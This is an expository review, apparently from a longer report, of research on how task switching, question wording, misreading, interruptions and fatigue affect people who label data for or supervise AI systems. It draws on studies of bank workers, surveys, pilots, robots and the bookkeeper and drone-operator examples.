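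The two results are compatible because the drawbacks of variety appear sooner than its benefits. Switching tasks slows people down immediately, while repetition keeps the procedure fresh in their minds. Boredom takes longer to build up. Workers also need time to notice that a trick from one task works in another, and they are unlikely to do so in the middle of a busy day. In the model, experience with one stage made workers faster up to about 6,300 tasks, or roughly 63 days at 100 tasks a day. Beyond that point, more experience with the same stage was associated with slower work. The records can't show whether the workers had stopped learning or had lost interest.

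Workers also got better at switching with practice. According to the model, the first task after a change took about 14% longer for someone who had never changed stage before, but only about 5% longer for someone who had done so nearly 1,500 times. New supervisors may therefore find a mixed stream of questions harder than experienced ones do, and a short experiment with beginners could overstate the slowdown for people who switch every day.

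The bank's computer system assigned the tasks, and Staats and Gino found no sign that it gave particular workers more variety than others. That makes it less likely that the better workers got the more varied work. But the 23% is a projection, and no trial had workers follow either schedule for 100 days. The projection assumes a specialist who has done 10,000 tasks at one stage, more than three standard deviations above the average, so it depends heavily on a part of the curve with few observations. Journals have retracted several other papers that Gino co-wrote because of concerns about their data. The general pattern is more believable than the exact figure, and another company's records would help to check it.

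Research on software maintenance gives some support. In *A Matter of Balance*, Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009) studied 88 people who completed 5,711 maintenance tasks. Specialisation made them more productive, while the effect of variety depended on the amount, and too much hindered learning. Neither data entry nor software maintenance is the same as supervising an AI system. Labelling is probably closer to the bank's data entry, because its tasks are short and repetitive. Staats and Gino say that their conclusions don't cover knowledge work such as surgery or science, and judging legal advice carefully might be that kind of work too.

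Short diversions are another way to relieve monotony. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) recruited 270 online workers, 30 for each combination of task and break. The workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether to merge two database entries, or identified the subjects of images. Some had occasional breaks with a comic, some had breaks with a small gambling game, and some had no breaks. They could stop whenever they wanted, so the number of tasks they completed was a sign of how engaging they found the work.

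Breaks helped most with the Wikipedia ratings. The fitted averages were about five ratings per person without breaks, 16 with the game and 25 with the comic. In the merging task, only the comic kept people working for significantly longer. In the image task, the game made people quit sooner, cutting the average from about 48 to 22. Identifying an image took little time or effort, so a game that required some thought may have felt like a distraction. Neither kind of break significantly changed speed or accuracy.

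Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) continued this work in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, using the same three kinds of task. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's online notes on the paper, the diversions could have been different tasks, forced breaks or games, and the researchers chose games. Rzeszotarski and colleagues had also used entertainment, so their results are better evidence for giving annotators breaks than for mixing their questions. Unlike a comic, a comparison query in the middle of a run of labels requires an answer.

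Lascău, Gould and colleagues (2019) surveyed 317 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and found that many preferred to change tasks often. People who dislike switching may have left the work before they became experienced, so the survey is weak evidence about employees whose job happens to include supervising an AI system. People who enjoy variety can also still be slower and make more errors after a switch.

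A system can provide variety without shuffling every question. With the invented times used above, dividing a day's 200 questions into four blocks adds less than four seconds compared with asking only one type, while random order adds more than three minutes. Staats and Gino recommend an even slower rotation, with one kind of task all day and a different kind on other days, although they didn't test that schedule directly. It is unclear whether changing every hour or every day relieves boredom as well as changing every few minutes.

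## When do people misread a question?

A careful, honest answer can still mislead an AI system if the person has misunderstood the question. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, give an example that shows how easily this could happen. A robot is learning to pour water from a bottle into a cup, and it asks its teacher four questions in a row:

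| Question | Answer | What the robot can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does height matter at the start of pouring? | No | Try starting positions at very different heights |
| Can I start pouring in this position? | Yes | Add the position to its model of good starts |
| Does height matter at the end of pouring? | Yes | Ask about end positions close to the usual height |
| Can I end pouring in this position? | No | Treat the position as a bad place to end |

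The first "no" gives the robot more freedom. Suppose the robot has seen pouring start about 20 cm above the cup, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and accepts any height within two standard deviations, from 16 to 24 cm. After hearing that height doesn't matter, it might raise the standard deviation to 8 cm and accept anything from 4 to 36 cm. The second "no", to the last question, reduces the robot's freedom by rejecting a single position. The robot can adjust its model to make that position less likely, or stop asking about that area.

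If the teacher takes the first question to mean "Is this height all right?" and thinks the arm is too low, they will say "no", and the robot will conclude that height is unimportant. Similarly, a teacher who is still thinking about whether height matters could answer "yes" to the last question, and the robot would record a bad end position as a good one.

Cakmak and Thomaz proposed this sequence as a way to combine query types but did not test it with people, so it doesn't show how often teachers get confused. They expected that going back and forth between the start and the end of pouring would be harder for the teacher than finishing one before beginning the other. They also suggested that the robot could move its arm along the feature it was asking about, which here would mean up and down. Such help may be necessary, since a few people in their later experiment with the robot Simon didn't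 understand its feature queries at first.

### The right answer in the wrong mode

Typing a password with Caps Lock on is a mode error. The person presses the correct keys for one keyboard setting while the keyboard is in another. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter on such mistakes, they happen only when the person loses track of the current mode and the device responds to the same input differently depending on the mode.

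Much of the research concerns aircraft. Suppose a cockpit dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another. A pilot who enters 33 would get a slope of 3.3 degrees in the first mode (about 800 feet per minute at a typical landing speed) and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the second. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, by Sarter and Woods, draws on several studies of airline pilots working with automated controls. It concludes that flexible automation places demands on pilots, because they have to understand and keep track of each extra mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* reports that mode problems were present in four accidents involving highly automated airliners, and lists mistaking the current mode as one of three main sources of such problems.

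A query type works like a mode because it determines what "yes" means. Imagine a software agent that asks, "May I delete the old backup?" and an hour later, in an identical box, "Should I keep the old backup?" Someone who wants the backup has to press "No" the first time and "Yes" the second. If they don't notice the change, they press "No" again and lose it. (Some approval prompts also hide what an action will do, and careful reading can't fix that.)

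This differs from the switch cost in the laboratory experiments. People who notice that the question has changed usually slow down while they adjust. Someone who hasn't noticed may answer as quickly as before, so a system that checks for hesitation would miss the mistake. The comparison with pilots is imperfect because a supervisor can read each prompt from the beginning, while a pilot may have to remember a mode chosen several minutes ago. The cockpit research explains how people could misread a prompt, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

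### Reversed statements in surveys

Many questionnaires mix statements such as "I feel tired" with reversed items such as "I feel fit". The reversed items are meant to catch people who agree with everything and to interrupt automatic answering. Before adding up the answers, researchers recode these items, so that on a five-point scale a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, a research review by Weijters and Baumgartner, supports using reversed items, but with caution, because they can make a questionnaire less reliable.

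In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) counted how often people answered a statement and its reverse on the same side of neutral, such as by agreeing that they were both tired and fit. The rate averaged about 20% across four experiments and an analysis of published data.

The rate was much lower among 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease. In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) analysed the patients' answers to a questionnaire with ten statements about fatigue and ten about fitness. They made ten pairs of statements with matching content but opposite directions, such as "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot". On average, 5.4% of patients contradicted themselves on a given pair, with rates from 2.0% to 9.9%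 across the pairs.

The two studies defined a contradiction differently, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Van Sonderen and colleagues required the two answers to be at least three points apart on the five-point scale after recoding. A patient who agreed mildly with both statements would give answers only two points apart, so Swain and colleagues would have counted the pair but van Sonderen and colleagues would not.

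People can also contradict themselves without misreading a question. The Dutch study compared statements worded in the same direction about slightly different aspects of fatigue, such as "I feel tired" and "I tire easily". On average, patients gave conflicting answers to these pairs 5.0% of the time. Reversing a statement therefore made answers about as inconsistent as slightly changing the aspect of fatigue it described. Van Sonderen and colleagues had expected reversed pairs to get fewer conflicting answers if reversing reduced bias, and they recommend wording all the statements in the same direction.

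The order of the statements also matters. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert asked 306 British adults to rate positive and negative statements about their self-esteem on a seven-point scale. One group saw alternating positive and negative statements. A second saw four statements of one kind, then two of the other. A third saw twelve unrelated statements between each self-esteem statement and the next.

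Someone who answers inconsistently rates both positive and negative statements too high, or both too low. Weijters and colleagues estimated how much this distortion varied between people, after allowing for a general tendency to agree. The typical distortion, which is the square root of the variance, was about 0.6 of a point after a run of four similar statements (variance 0.37), 0.4 when positive and negative statements alternated (0.17) and 0.3 when the statements were far apart (0.10). People who have just seen several similar statements seem to expect another one and answer what they expected to see. However, answers contained more random error when the statements were far apart.

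Weijters and colleagues tested this explanation more directly with 595 American online workers, who rated statements about optimism. A later item told them not to choose any answer and just to click the button to continue. The 4.2% who chose an answer anyway also rated the optimism statements less consistently, but this connection was no stronger among people who had seen a run. That counts somewhat against the explanation, but only about 25 people failed the check, roughly eight per arrangement, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

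A stream of queries from an AI system can resemble the run of four. An annotator might answer "Is this calculation correct?" forty times and then see "Does this calculation contain a mistake?" The survey results suggest that the annotator is at risk of misreading the new question, though the risk may not be the same size as in surveys. Survey respondents describe their own feelings, usually without training or feedback, while annotators often have written instructions and someone checking their work.

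### Not reading, or not understanding

A person may miss the word "not" in a question because they are skimming. They may also read the question carefully and still get confused when working out whether they agree. Paying more attention would prevent the first mistake but do little to prevent the second.

Swain and colleagues found that the more mental steps people needed to compare a statement with what they believed, the longer they took and the more often they answered wrongly. Neither inattention nor a habit of agreeing could explain this pattern. Van Sonderen and colleagues point out that a statement's difficulty also depends on the person. "I am tired" is easy for a tired person, who only has to confirm it, while "I am fit" is a little harder because they have to deny it. The reverse is true for a fit person. Similarly, annotators may find "Is this reply free of errors?" easier to answer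 about a good reply than about a bad one.

Misunderstandings can take several forms. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, distinguish errors with a negation ("not talkative"), errors with an opposite word ("quiet") and errors with any statement that points in the other direction. Each produces its own pattern of answers. These are the patterns for a talkative person:

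| Statement | Correct answer | Misreads "not" | Misreads the opposite word | Misreads the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Not talkative | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Quiet | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Not quiet | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Baumgartner and colleagues then recorded people's eye movements to find out why they made such errors. People who answered a difficult statement wrongly probably didn't pay enough attention if they spent no extra time looking at it, and probably found it hard to understand if they looked for longer. The results suggest that difficulty may cause more of these errors than survey researchers have traditionally thought. The method is imperfect because a person can look at a sentence while thinking about something else.

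It is less clear which wording causes the most trouble. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for writing questionnaires, warns that simply adding "not" carries a higher risk of confusion. But in an example from *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, a talk about the eye-movement research, Baumgartner found the clearest problem with opposite words. Answers about being "talkative" tracked people's extraversion far more closely than answers about being "quiet" (factor loadings of 1.17 and 0.36), with "not talkative" in between at 0.75. Misreading may not explain all of that difference, because a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work.

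Reading ability probably also matters. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites research in which as many as 53% of children in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negatively worded statements. Adult annotators should do much better, although many work in a second language.

### How a few misreadings can spoil a set of labels

People tend to make ordinary mistakes on hard items, but a misreading can reverse their answer even on an easy one. These reversals are especially damaging when one of the answers is rare.

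Suppose annotators check 2,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are harmful. They are asked "Is this reply safe?", but most of their other work asks "Is this reply harmful?", and 5% of the time they answer that question instead. If they make no other mistakes, they mark 95 of the 1,900 safe replies as harmful, along with 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The labels are 95% accurate overall, but half of the 190 replies marked as harmful are safe, so this set would be poor training data for a filter meant to detect harm.

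Wording can influence people's answers even when they understand the question. In the British self-esteem experiment, people rated themselves about 0.3 of a point lower when the first statement was negative. Weijters and colleagues suggest that a negative statement brings negative memories to mind, which affect later answers. They did not find the same effect in the optimism experiment, so it may be small or depend on the subject. Asking an annotator "What is wrong with this reply?" might similarly lower a rating they give straight afterwards. Clearer wording for the rating question wouldn't remove the effect, because the annotator would already have understood both questions.

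People also interpret words such as "harmful" and "better" differently. One annotator may take "harmful" to mean dangerous and another, offensive. Both can read the question attentively and apply their own meaning consistently for months. A test with reversed questions won't detect the problem, because neither annotator has missed a "not".

### What the person needs to know about the question

Some questions are unclear because the system leaves out what it already knows. If a lost robot asks "Where am I?", a person could reasonably answer "Pittsburgh", "the third floor" or "next to the kitchen". If the robot adds that it is probably outside room 312 but might be outside room 314, the person can tell what kind of answer it needs.

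Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, investigated whether people answer more accurately when a robot adds information about the context or about its own uncertainty. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, asked a similar question about software. In one study, people labelled records of their own activities. In another, people sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted. The questions differed in how much context they gave, whether they included the system's uncertainty or its predicted answer, and whether they asked for feedback. Rosenthal and Dey could check the answers about strangers against what those strangers had reported, which is a better standard than agreement between annotators, who might all misread a question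 in the same way.

*Phrasing Questions* (2009) proposes that a robot should word its questions so that people can see why it is asking and what sort of answer would help. Knowing the reason for a question can resolve an ambiguity in it. If the pouring robot explained that it wanted to practise with taller bottles, few teachers would think its question about height referred to its current position.

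Adding the system's predicted answer is riskier. It shows people what form the answer should take, but someone who still doesn't understand the question can say "yes" and appear to have confirmed the prediction.

### Telling misreading from real disagreement

When two annotators give different answers about whether a reply is harmful, they may disagree, or one of them may have misread the question. Asking each of them again with the opposite wording can help tell which, because someone who thinks the reply is harmful should say "yes" to "Is this harmful?" and "no" to "Is this safe?"

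Suppose 1,000 annotators all think a reply is safe, and each answers two questions about it, with a 5% chance of misreading each one. About 95 of them will contradict themselves (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%). Only two or three will misread both and so appear to believe the reply is harmful (0.05² = 0.25%). If 200 people consistently call the reply harmful, nearly all of them must mean it. The calculation assumes that one misreading doesn't make another more likely, which is false for people who have misunderstood the word "harmful". To find them, a project has to ask annotators for their reasons or have them explain the question in their own words.

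Contradictory answers can also be sincere. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* argues that people in the middle of a scale can logically reject both ends, as when someone of average height says they are neither tall nor short. A reply may also be neither good nor bad. Contradictions are therefore weak evidence of misreading when a reply is borderline, but much stronger evidence when it is obviously good or bad. Projects can check for misreading with the golden questions they already use to check accuracy, if those questions are easy and come in both regular and reversed wordings.

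The timing of errors also helps distinguish a misread question from a difference of opinion. If an annotator's errors come mostly just after the wording changes, and mostly on items where the old question would have had a different answer, the annotator was probably still answering the old question. There is no reason to expect differences of opinion to follow that pattern.

A misreading can be even easier to detect when a rating scale changes direction. If 1 used to be the best score and 5 is now the best, an annotator who misses the change will give 1 to replies that everyone else gives 5, and 2 to replies that everyone else gives 4. Subtracting each of their scores from 6 will bring them back into line with the group's. A person with unusual taste might also disagree with the group about almost everything, but they would have done so before the scale changed.

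Response times can help a project decide how to fix the misreadings it has found. If people who misread a question took no longer than they take to answer ordinary questions correctly, they were probably skimming, and a more visible change of wording might prevent the error. If they took much longer, they probably noticed the change and struggled with it, so the question needs rewriting.

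## What does an interrupting question cost?

Someone supervising a software agent is often in the middle of other work when a question arrives, whereas an annotator labeling photographs is usually free for the next one. The supervisor has to leave that work to answer, then find their place again, and may return to the wrong one. A day of such questions can be stressful even if each is easy.

### From the alert to the next step

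Suppose a bookkeeper is checking 40 invoices against a ledger while an AI agent handles her email. She has reached the total on invoice 17 when the agent asks permission to send a customer a reminder.

A banner alerts a woman working through invoices. She takes a moment to leave the invoice, perhaps putting a finger on the line. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) call the time between an alert and the interruption the interruption lag. She then reads the reminder, approves it and turns back to the ledger to work out where she was. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and her next step on the invoices.

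If a bookkeeper takes two seconds to leave a task, six to answer the question and four to resume the task, the agent's log will show a response time of eight seconds and omit the last four. Over 30 such questions, the bookkeeper would lose six minutes, of which the log would show only four.

She might also skip invoice 17 altogether. McFarlane (2002) describes a similar mistake in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. An air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist, and the crew never went back to it. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

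### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton's theory, known as memory for goals, treats an intention such as "check the total on invoice 17" as an ordinary memory. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Activation rises when the person calls the goal to mind and fades when they don't:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time since they formed it.

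The theory assumes that people can retrieve a goal about ten times per second while they concentrate on it. If the bookkeeper concentrates on invoice 17 for two seconds, its activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. If she then doesn't think about it, its activation a minute later is ln(20/√60), or 0.95. A new goal she has just concentrated on for two seconds, such as checking the customer's name in the reminder, has an activation of 2.65. Invoice 17 would have needed about 5.5 times as many retrievals to match it. Measuring time in other units would change these values but not the gap between them. She will usually retrieve the new goal because it is more active, but activation fluctuates at random, so she will occasionally retrieve invoice 17 instead.

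According to the formula, goals fade quickly at first and then more slowly. A goal loses as much activation between 5 and 20 seconds as between one and four minutes. Lengthening a question from 5 to 20 seconds should therefore matter about as much as lengthening it from one minute to four.

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) ran three experiments and found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. The resumption times after interruptions of up to a minute supported the idea that goals fade from memory. Demanding questions may do more harm because they give people less opportunity to keep the old goal in mind. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle in which pieces are rearranged to match a pattern, and also found slower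 resumption after longer and more complex interruptions. Switching between two kinds of task couldn't explain the results by itself.

To recover a faded goal, a person needs a cue, such as a finger on the right line or a highlighted cell. The cue works only if the person linked it to the goal before leaving the task and notices it on returning. They can make that link during the interruption lag.

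In other experiments with the same puzzle, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested both parts of this idea. People resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed when they came back. An AI system that immediately covers the screen with a question gives people no time to prepare, and one that rearranges a document while people are answering may remove the cues they were relying on.

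Altmann and Trafton first tested their model on a related puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, in which people have to set aside some goals while they pursue others. Their ideas about outside interruptions were predictions, so the later experiments are a fairer test of those ideas. Trafton and Harrison's *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (2023) extends the theory to intentions that people remember when they see a particular cue.

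### Interruptions of a few seconds

Even an interruption of about three seconds can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in "UNRAVEL". Each step required a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for example, the student decided whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next.

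After every six steps on average, 200 of the students had to type four characters before continuing, and the other 100 had to type two.

| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step just after it | Wrong step on the next four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 s | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two characters | 2.8 s | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about four extra errors per hundred, and the shorter ones about two. At those rates, a person who answers 30 quick questions a day would lose their place about once a day.

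The harm was limited to the first step after an interruption, and students who chose the right step carried it out as accurately as usual. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip the next one. The bookkeeper would lose a few seconds by repeating a check, but skipping one could let a wrong invoice through.

Altmann and colleagues think that one step of the task normally helps bring the next to mind, and that even a brief shift of attention breaks this chain. Fading memory alone can't explain the errors, because typing two characters took no longer than an ordinary step and so gave the students no extra time to forget their place.

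The students barely hesitated before making these mistakes. Their first step took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruptions, compared with 2.73 seconds on later steps, and the shorter interruptions caused no detectable delay. In most earlier experiments, people had resumed much more slowly but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that many of those tasks displayed more information that people could use to work out where they had been. A ledger with a tick beside each finished invoice is more like those displays, so interruptions would probably slow the bookkeeper down. If she were keeping count in her head, she would be more likely to make a mistake.

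Interruptions may do less harm to work that doesn't depend on a fixed order. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no evidence that an interruption changed how people gathered information before making a choice, or that it made their choices worse overall. People seemed to remember some of what they had learned before the interruption and use it afterwards. A manager comparing three suppliers may therefore recover more easily than a nurse following a procedure from memory.

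### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer three sets of 12 emails as quickly, correctly and politely as they could. During two of the sets, their "boss" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. In one set the boss's questions were about human resources, and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

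| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails | 22.8 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
| Average length of an email | 31.5 words | 29.2 words | 30.2 words |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People spent about 10% less time on the emails when the boss interrupted them, partly because they wrote less. Their speed in words per minute rose only 4 to 6%. The times exclude the interruptions themselves, so they don't show that people finished the whole session sooner. Interrupted people also reported more effort and time pressure.

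Mark and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. The experiment measured only the total time, so people may still have been slow just after each interruption and caught up later.

The emails had no more errors and were no less polite. But Mark and colleagues counted typing and spelling mistakes as errors, and measured politeness by phrases such as "please" and "thank you". A short email could do well on both measures and still leave out something the recipient needed.

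Questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs, although office workers in an earlier field study had said interruptions related to their current task were helpful. A question from an AI system may therefore disrupt someone even when it concerns the document on their screen.

Each set took only about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would get used to the interruptions or wear themselves out. The findings may also depend on the task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, found that interruptions made people take longer but didn't affect their stress or sense of pressure, the opposite of both main findings here. The safer conclusion is that people can sometimes make up for lost time, not that interruptions make them efficient. A company that measures only its staff's output could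 miss the extra strain.

### Who should choose the moment?

McFarlane compared four ways of deciding when an interruption reaches a person. He illustrates them with an operator who is steering an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for information that could affect the mission:

- **Immediate:** the agents interrupt at once, and the operator has to stop steering and respond.
- **Negotiated:** the agents announce that they have something to ask, and the operator decides when to deal with it.
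- **Mediated:** another program judges when the operator can be interrupted.
- **Scheduled:** the agents save their questions for set times, such as every 15 minutes.

In the experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce on the stretcher in three different places. The computer also kept presenting a small matching task, in which the player chose one of two coloured shapes. This task hid the game while the diplomats kept falling. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 diplomats and 80 matching tasks.

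In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each matching task, and players switched to it when they liked. The mediated version generally held the tasks back until few diplomats were in the air. Every 25 seconds, the scheduled version presented any tasks that had accumulated.

All four versions made people worse at the game than they were without interruptions. One player saved 80 of 118 diplomats in two uninterrupted rounds. The same player saved 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate ones, 46 with mediated ones and 39 with scheduled ones. Across all the players, the best method depended on the aim:

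| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Answering matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Leaving few matching tasks undone | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Avoiding wrong matches | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching tasks less often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

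Players made more wrong matches with immediate interruptions partly because they completed more of the matching tasks. The percentage of attempted tasks they got wrong with immediate interruptions clearly differed only from the percentage with scheduled interruptions.

McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions, which let people choose when to respond, unless small delays are critical. For an AI agent, that might mean showing a small marker when a question is waiting and using a full-screen alert only for urgent problems, such as a payment about to go to the wrong account. However, people may leave questions waiting, and an agent that needs permission may have to stop work until they answer.

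In this experiment, players didn't save significantly more diplomats with mediation than when they were interrupted immediately. The program judged how busy players were only by counting the diplomats on the screen, while players could also judge whether they had time to reach the next one. Mediation might help more with a better measure of how busy people are.

Scheduled interruptions may have produced poor results because players had to finish all the accumulated matching tasks while the game continued out of sight. With 80 tasks in each round, about seven would have accumulated every 25 seconds. The result is therefore weak evidence about batching questions for someone whose work can wait, such as a bookkeeper updating a ledger.

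McFarlane calls his guidelines tentative, partly because the experiment used an artificial task. The task resembles ordinary office work less than it resembles the work of an emergency dispatcher or a drone operator, who can't pause events to answer a question.

A system also can't easily identify who copes well with interruptions by asking people. Players' descriptions of their own skills before the experiment were not strongly related to their performance. They did tend to perform better on several measures with the methods they said afterwards that they preferred, though, which is a reason to let people try different settings before they choose one.

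### Questions in the middle of teaching

The experiment with the robot Simon also compared ways of timing questions, although the participants had no other task to return to. In one version people invited the questions, and in another Simon decided when to ask, such as when more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing new.

Simon learned about as well when people invited its questions, or when it chose when to ask, as it did when it asked constantly. When Cakmak and colleagues asked people to choose between the first two methods, two-thirds preferred to invite questions. People who disliked letting Simon choose found its questions confusing because they seemed to come at random. Some of the remaining third liked letting Simon choose because it took less effort. People also sometimes forgot to invite questions.

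People felt significantly less in control when the robot, Simon, asked constant questions than in any other version. Even so, their average rating was close to equal control, at 4.46 on a scale where 1 meant that the person had complete control, 4 meant equal control and 7 meant that Simon had complete control.

Cakmak and colleagues suggest two reasons why constant questions still had the highest compliance. In the other versions, Simon could already determine the answers to a larger share of its questions, because it could ask people to change only one piece at a time and sometimes needed an intermediate step to reach its target arrangement. People who had been in charge from the start may also have been reluctant to drop their own plan when Simon finally asked something.

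The experiment is better evidence for letting people decide when to take questions than for asking fewer of them. Amershi and colleagues treated it as a warning against constant questions, but the two-thirds who preferred to invite questions weren't offered constant ones as the alternative.

Questions didn't significantly shorten the teaching. People underestimated how much Simon had learned and kept teaching after it had mastered the concept. A robot that can show when it has finished learning could save its teacher some of that time.

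### Asking now or asking later

Saving a question until the person has finished a task avoids an interruption, but by then they may have forgotten what the question is about. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with 18 people who wore smart glasses while tidying a simulated home. The glasses let a household robot see what each person was handling, but the robot also needed to learn things it couldn't tell by looking, such as who owned a cup and where it belonged.

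Each person tidied three sets of five objects. In one round they told the robot whatever they thought it should know. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in another it asked after they had finished. It could ask up to three questions about each object. The researchers balanced the order of the rounds, and people rated each one on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant a greater burden:

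| Burden | Person decides what to teach | Questions during tidying | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |

Postponing the questions, rather than asking them during tidying, made people work harder to remember how they had handled each object (p = 0.004). One participant went back to the table to look at an object before answering. Someone who was still holding the object didn't need to remember as much.

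People felt more interrupted by questions during tidying than by questions afterwards, but this evidence is weaker. The direct comparison was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the test across all three rounds was not (p = 0.096). The system's delays may have contributed. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

Eleven of the 18 people liked questions during tidying best, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach. One person said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards." Another preferred to answer later in a comfortable place, even if that meant remembering more. Overall workload was practically the same in all three rounds, so an average workload score would not have shown these differences.

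The finding about recall depends on one questionnaire item. Hu and colleagues had planned to combine it with two others, but the answers to the three items were too inconsistent, and the other two showed no significant difference between asking during tidying and asking afterwards. The participants were aged 19 to 33, mostly undergraduates, and pretended the objects were their own. The results concern how people felt, so they don't show which timing produced more accurate answers.

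Memory for goals helps to explain why neither timing is always best. A question during a task takes people away from the cues they need to resume it, while a question afterwards may come when the cues they need to answer it are gone. Tidying a cup is easy to resume, which may be why many people were willing to stop. They might have been less willing if they had been adding up a column of figures.

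The same trade-off applies to a programmer supervising a coding agent. If the agent asks at once which of two date formats to use, the programmer still remembers the instruction but may lose track of the bug they are fixing. If it waits an hour, they can fix the bug first but may have to reread the code to answer. A delayed question would be easier to answer if the agent included the original instruction and the relevant lines of code. The agent could also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer while the programmer reaches a convenient stopping point.

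## Do answers get worse during a long session?

People who watch a display for rare signals often start to miss more of them within half an hour. People who work at their own pace decline much less. Specialists have read 200 mammograms in a row without clearly missing more cancers, and survey respondents have made 30 choices in a row with only a slight drop in the quality of their answers. When answers get worse, people usually blame fatigue, but they use that word for several different problems.

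### Four meanings of fatigue

Suppose an annotator spends three hours looking for dangerous advice in chatbot replies and catches less of it in the third hour than in the first. She may have stopped expecting any, because nearly every reply so far was harmless. She may be too tired to follow a complicated reply, or so bored that her mind drifts. Or she may have decided that careful reading isn't worth the trouble. Each explanation predicts something different:

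| Cause | Likely change during the session | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling detection of rare signals | More misses, often with fewer false alarms | More frequent signals |
| Mental tiredness | More errors on hard items, even when the person tries | Rest |
| Boredom | Occasional lapses, even on easy items | A different task |
| Saving effort | Faster answers and more shortcuts | A reward for accuracy |

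The causes also feed each other. Careful thought may feel more unpleasant to a tired person, who then does less of it, so tiredness and saving effort can produce the same hasty answers. The annotator's reaction to a change is often more informative than the decline itself. If a small bonus for accuracy restores her performance at once, she was probably still able to do the work. (Habituation to a repeated prompt is a separate problem, since it can happen to someone who is wide awake.)

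### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the laboratory work that followed. Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

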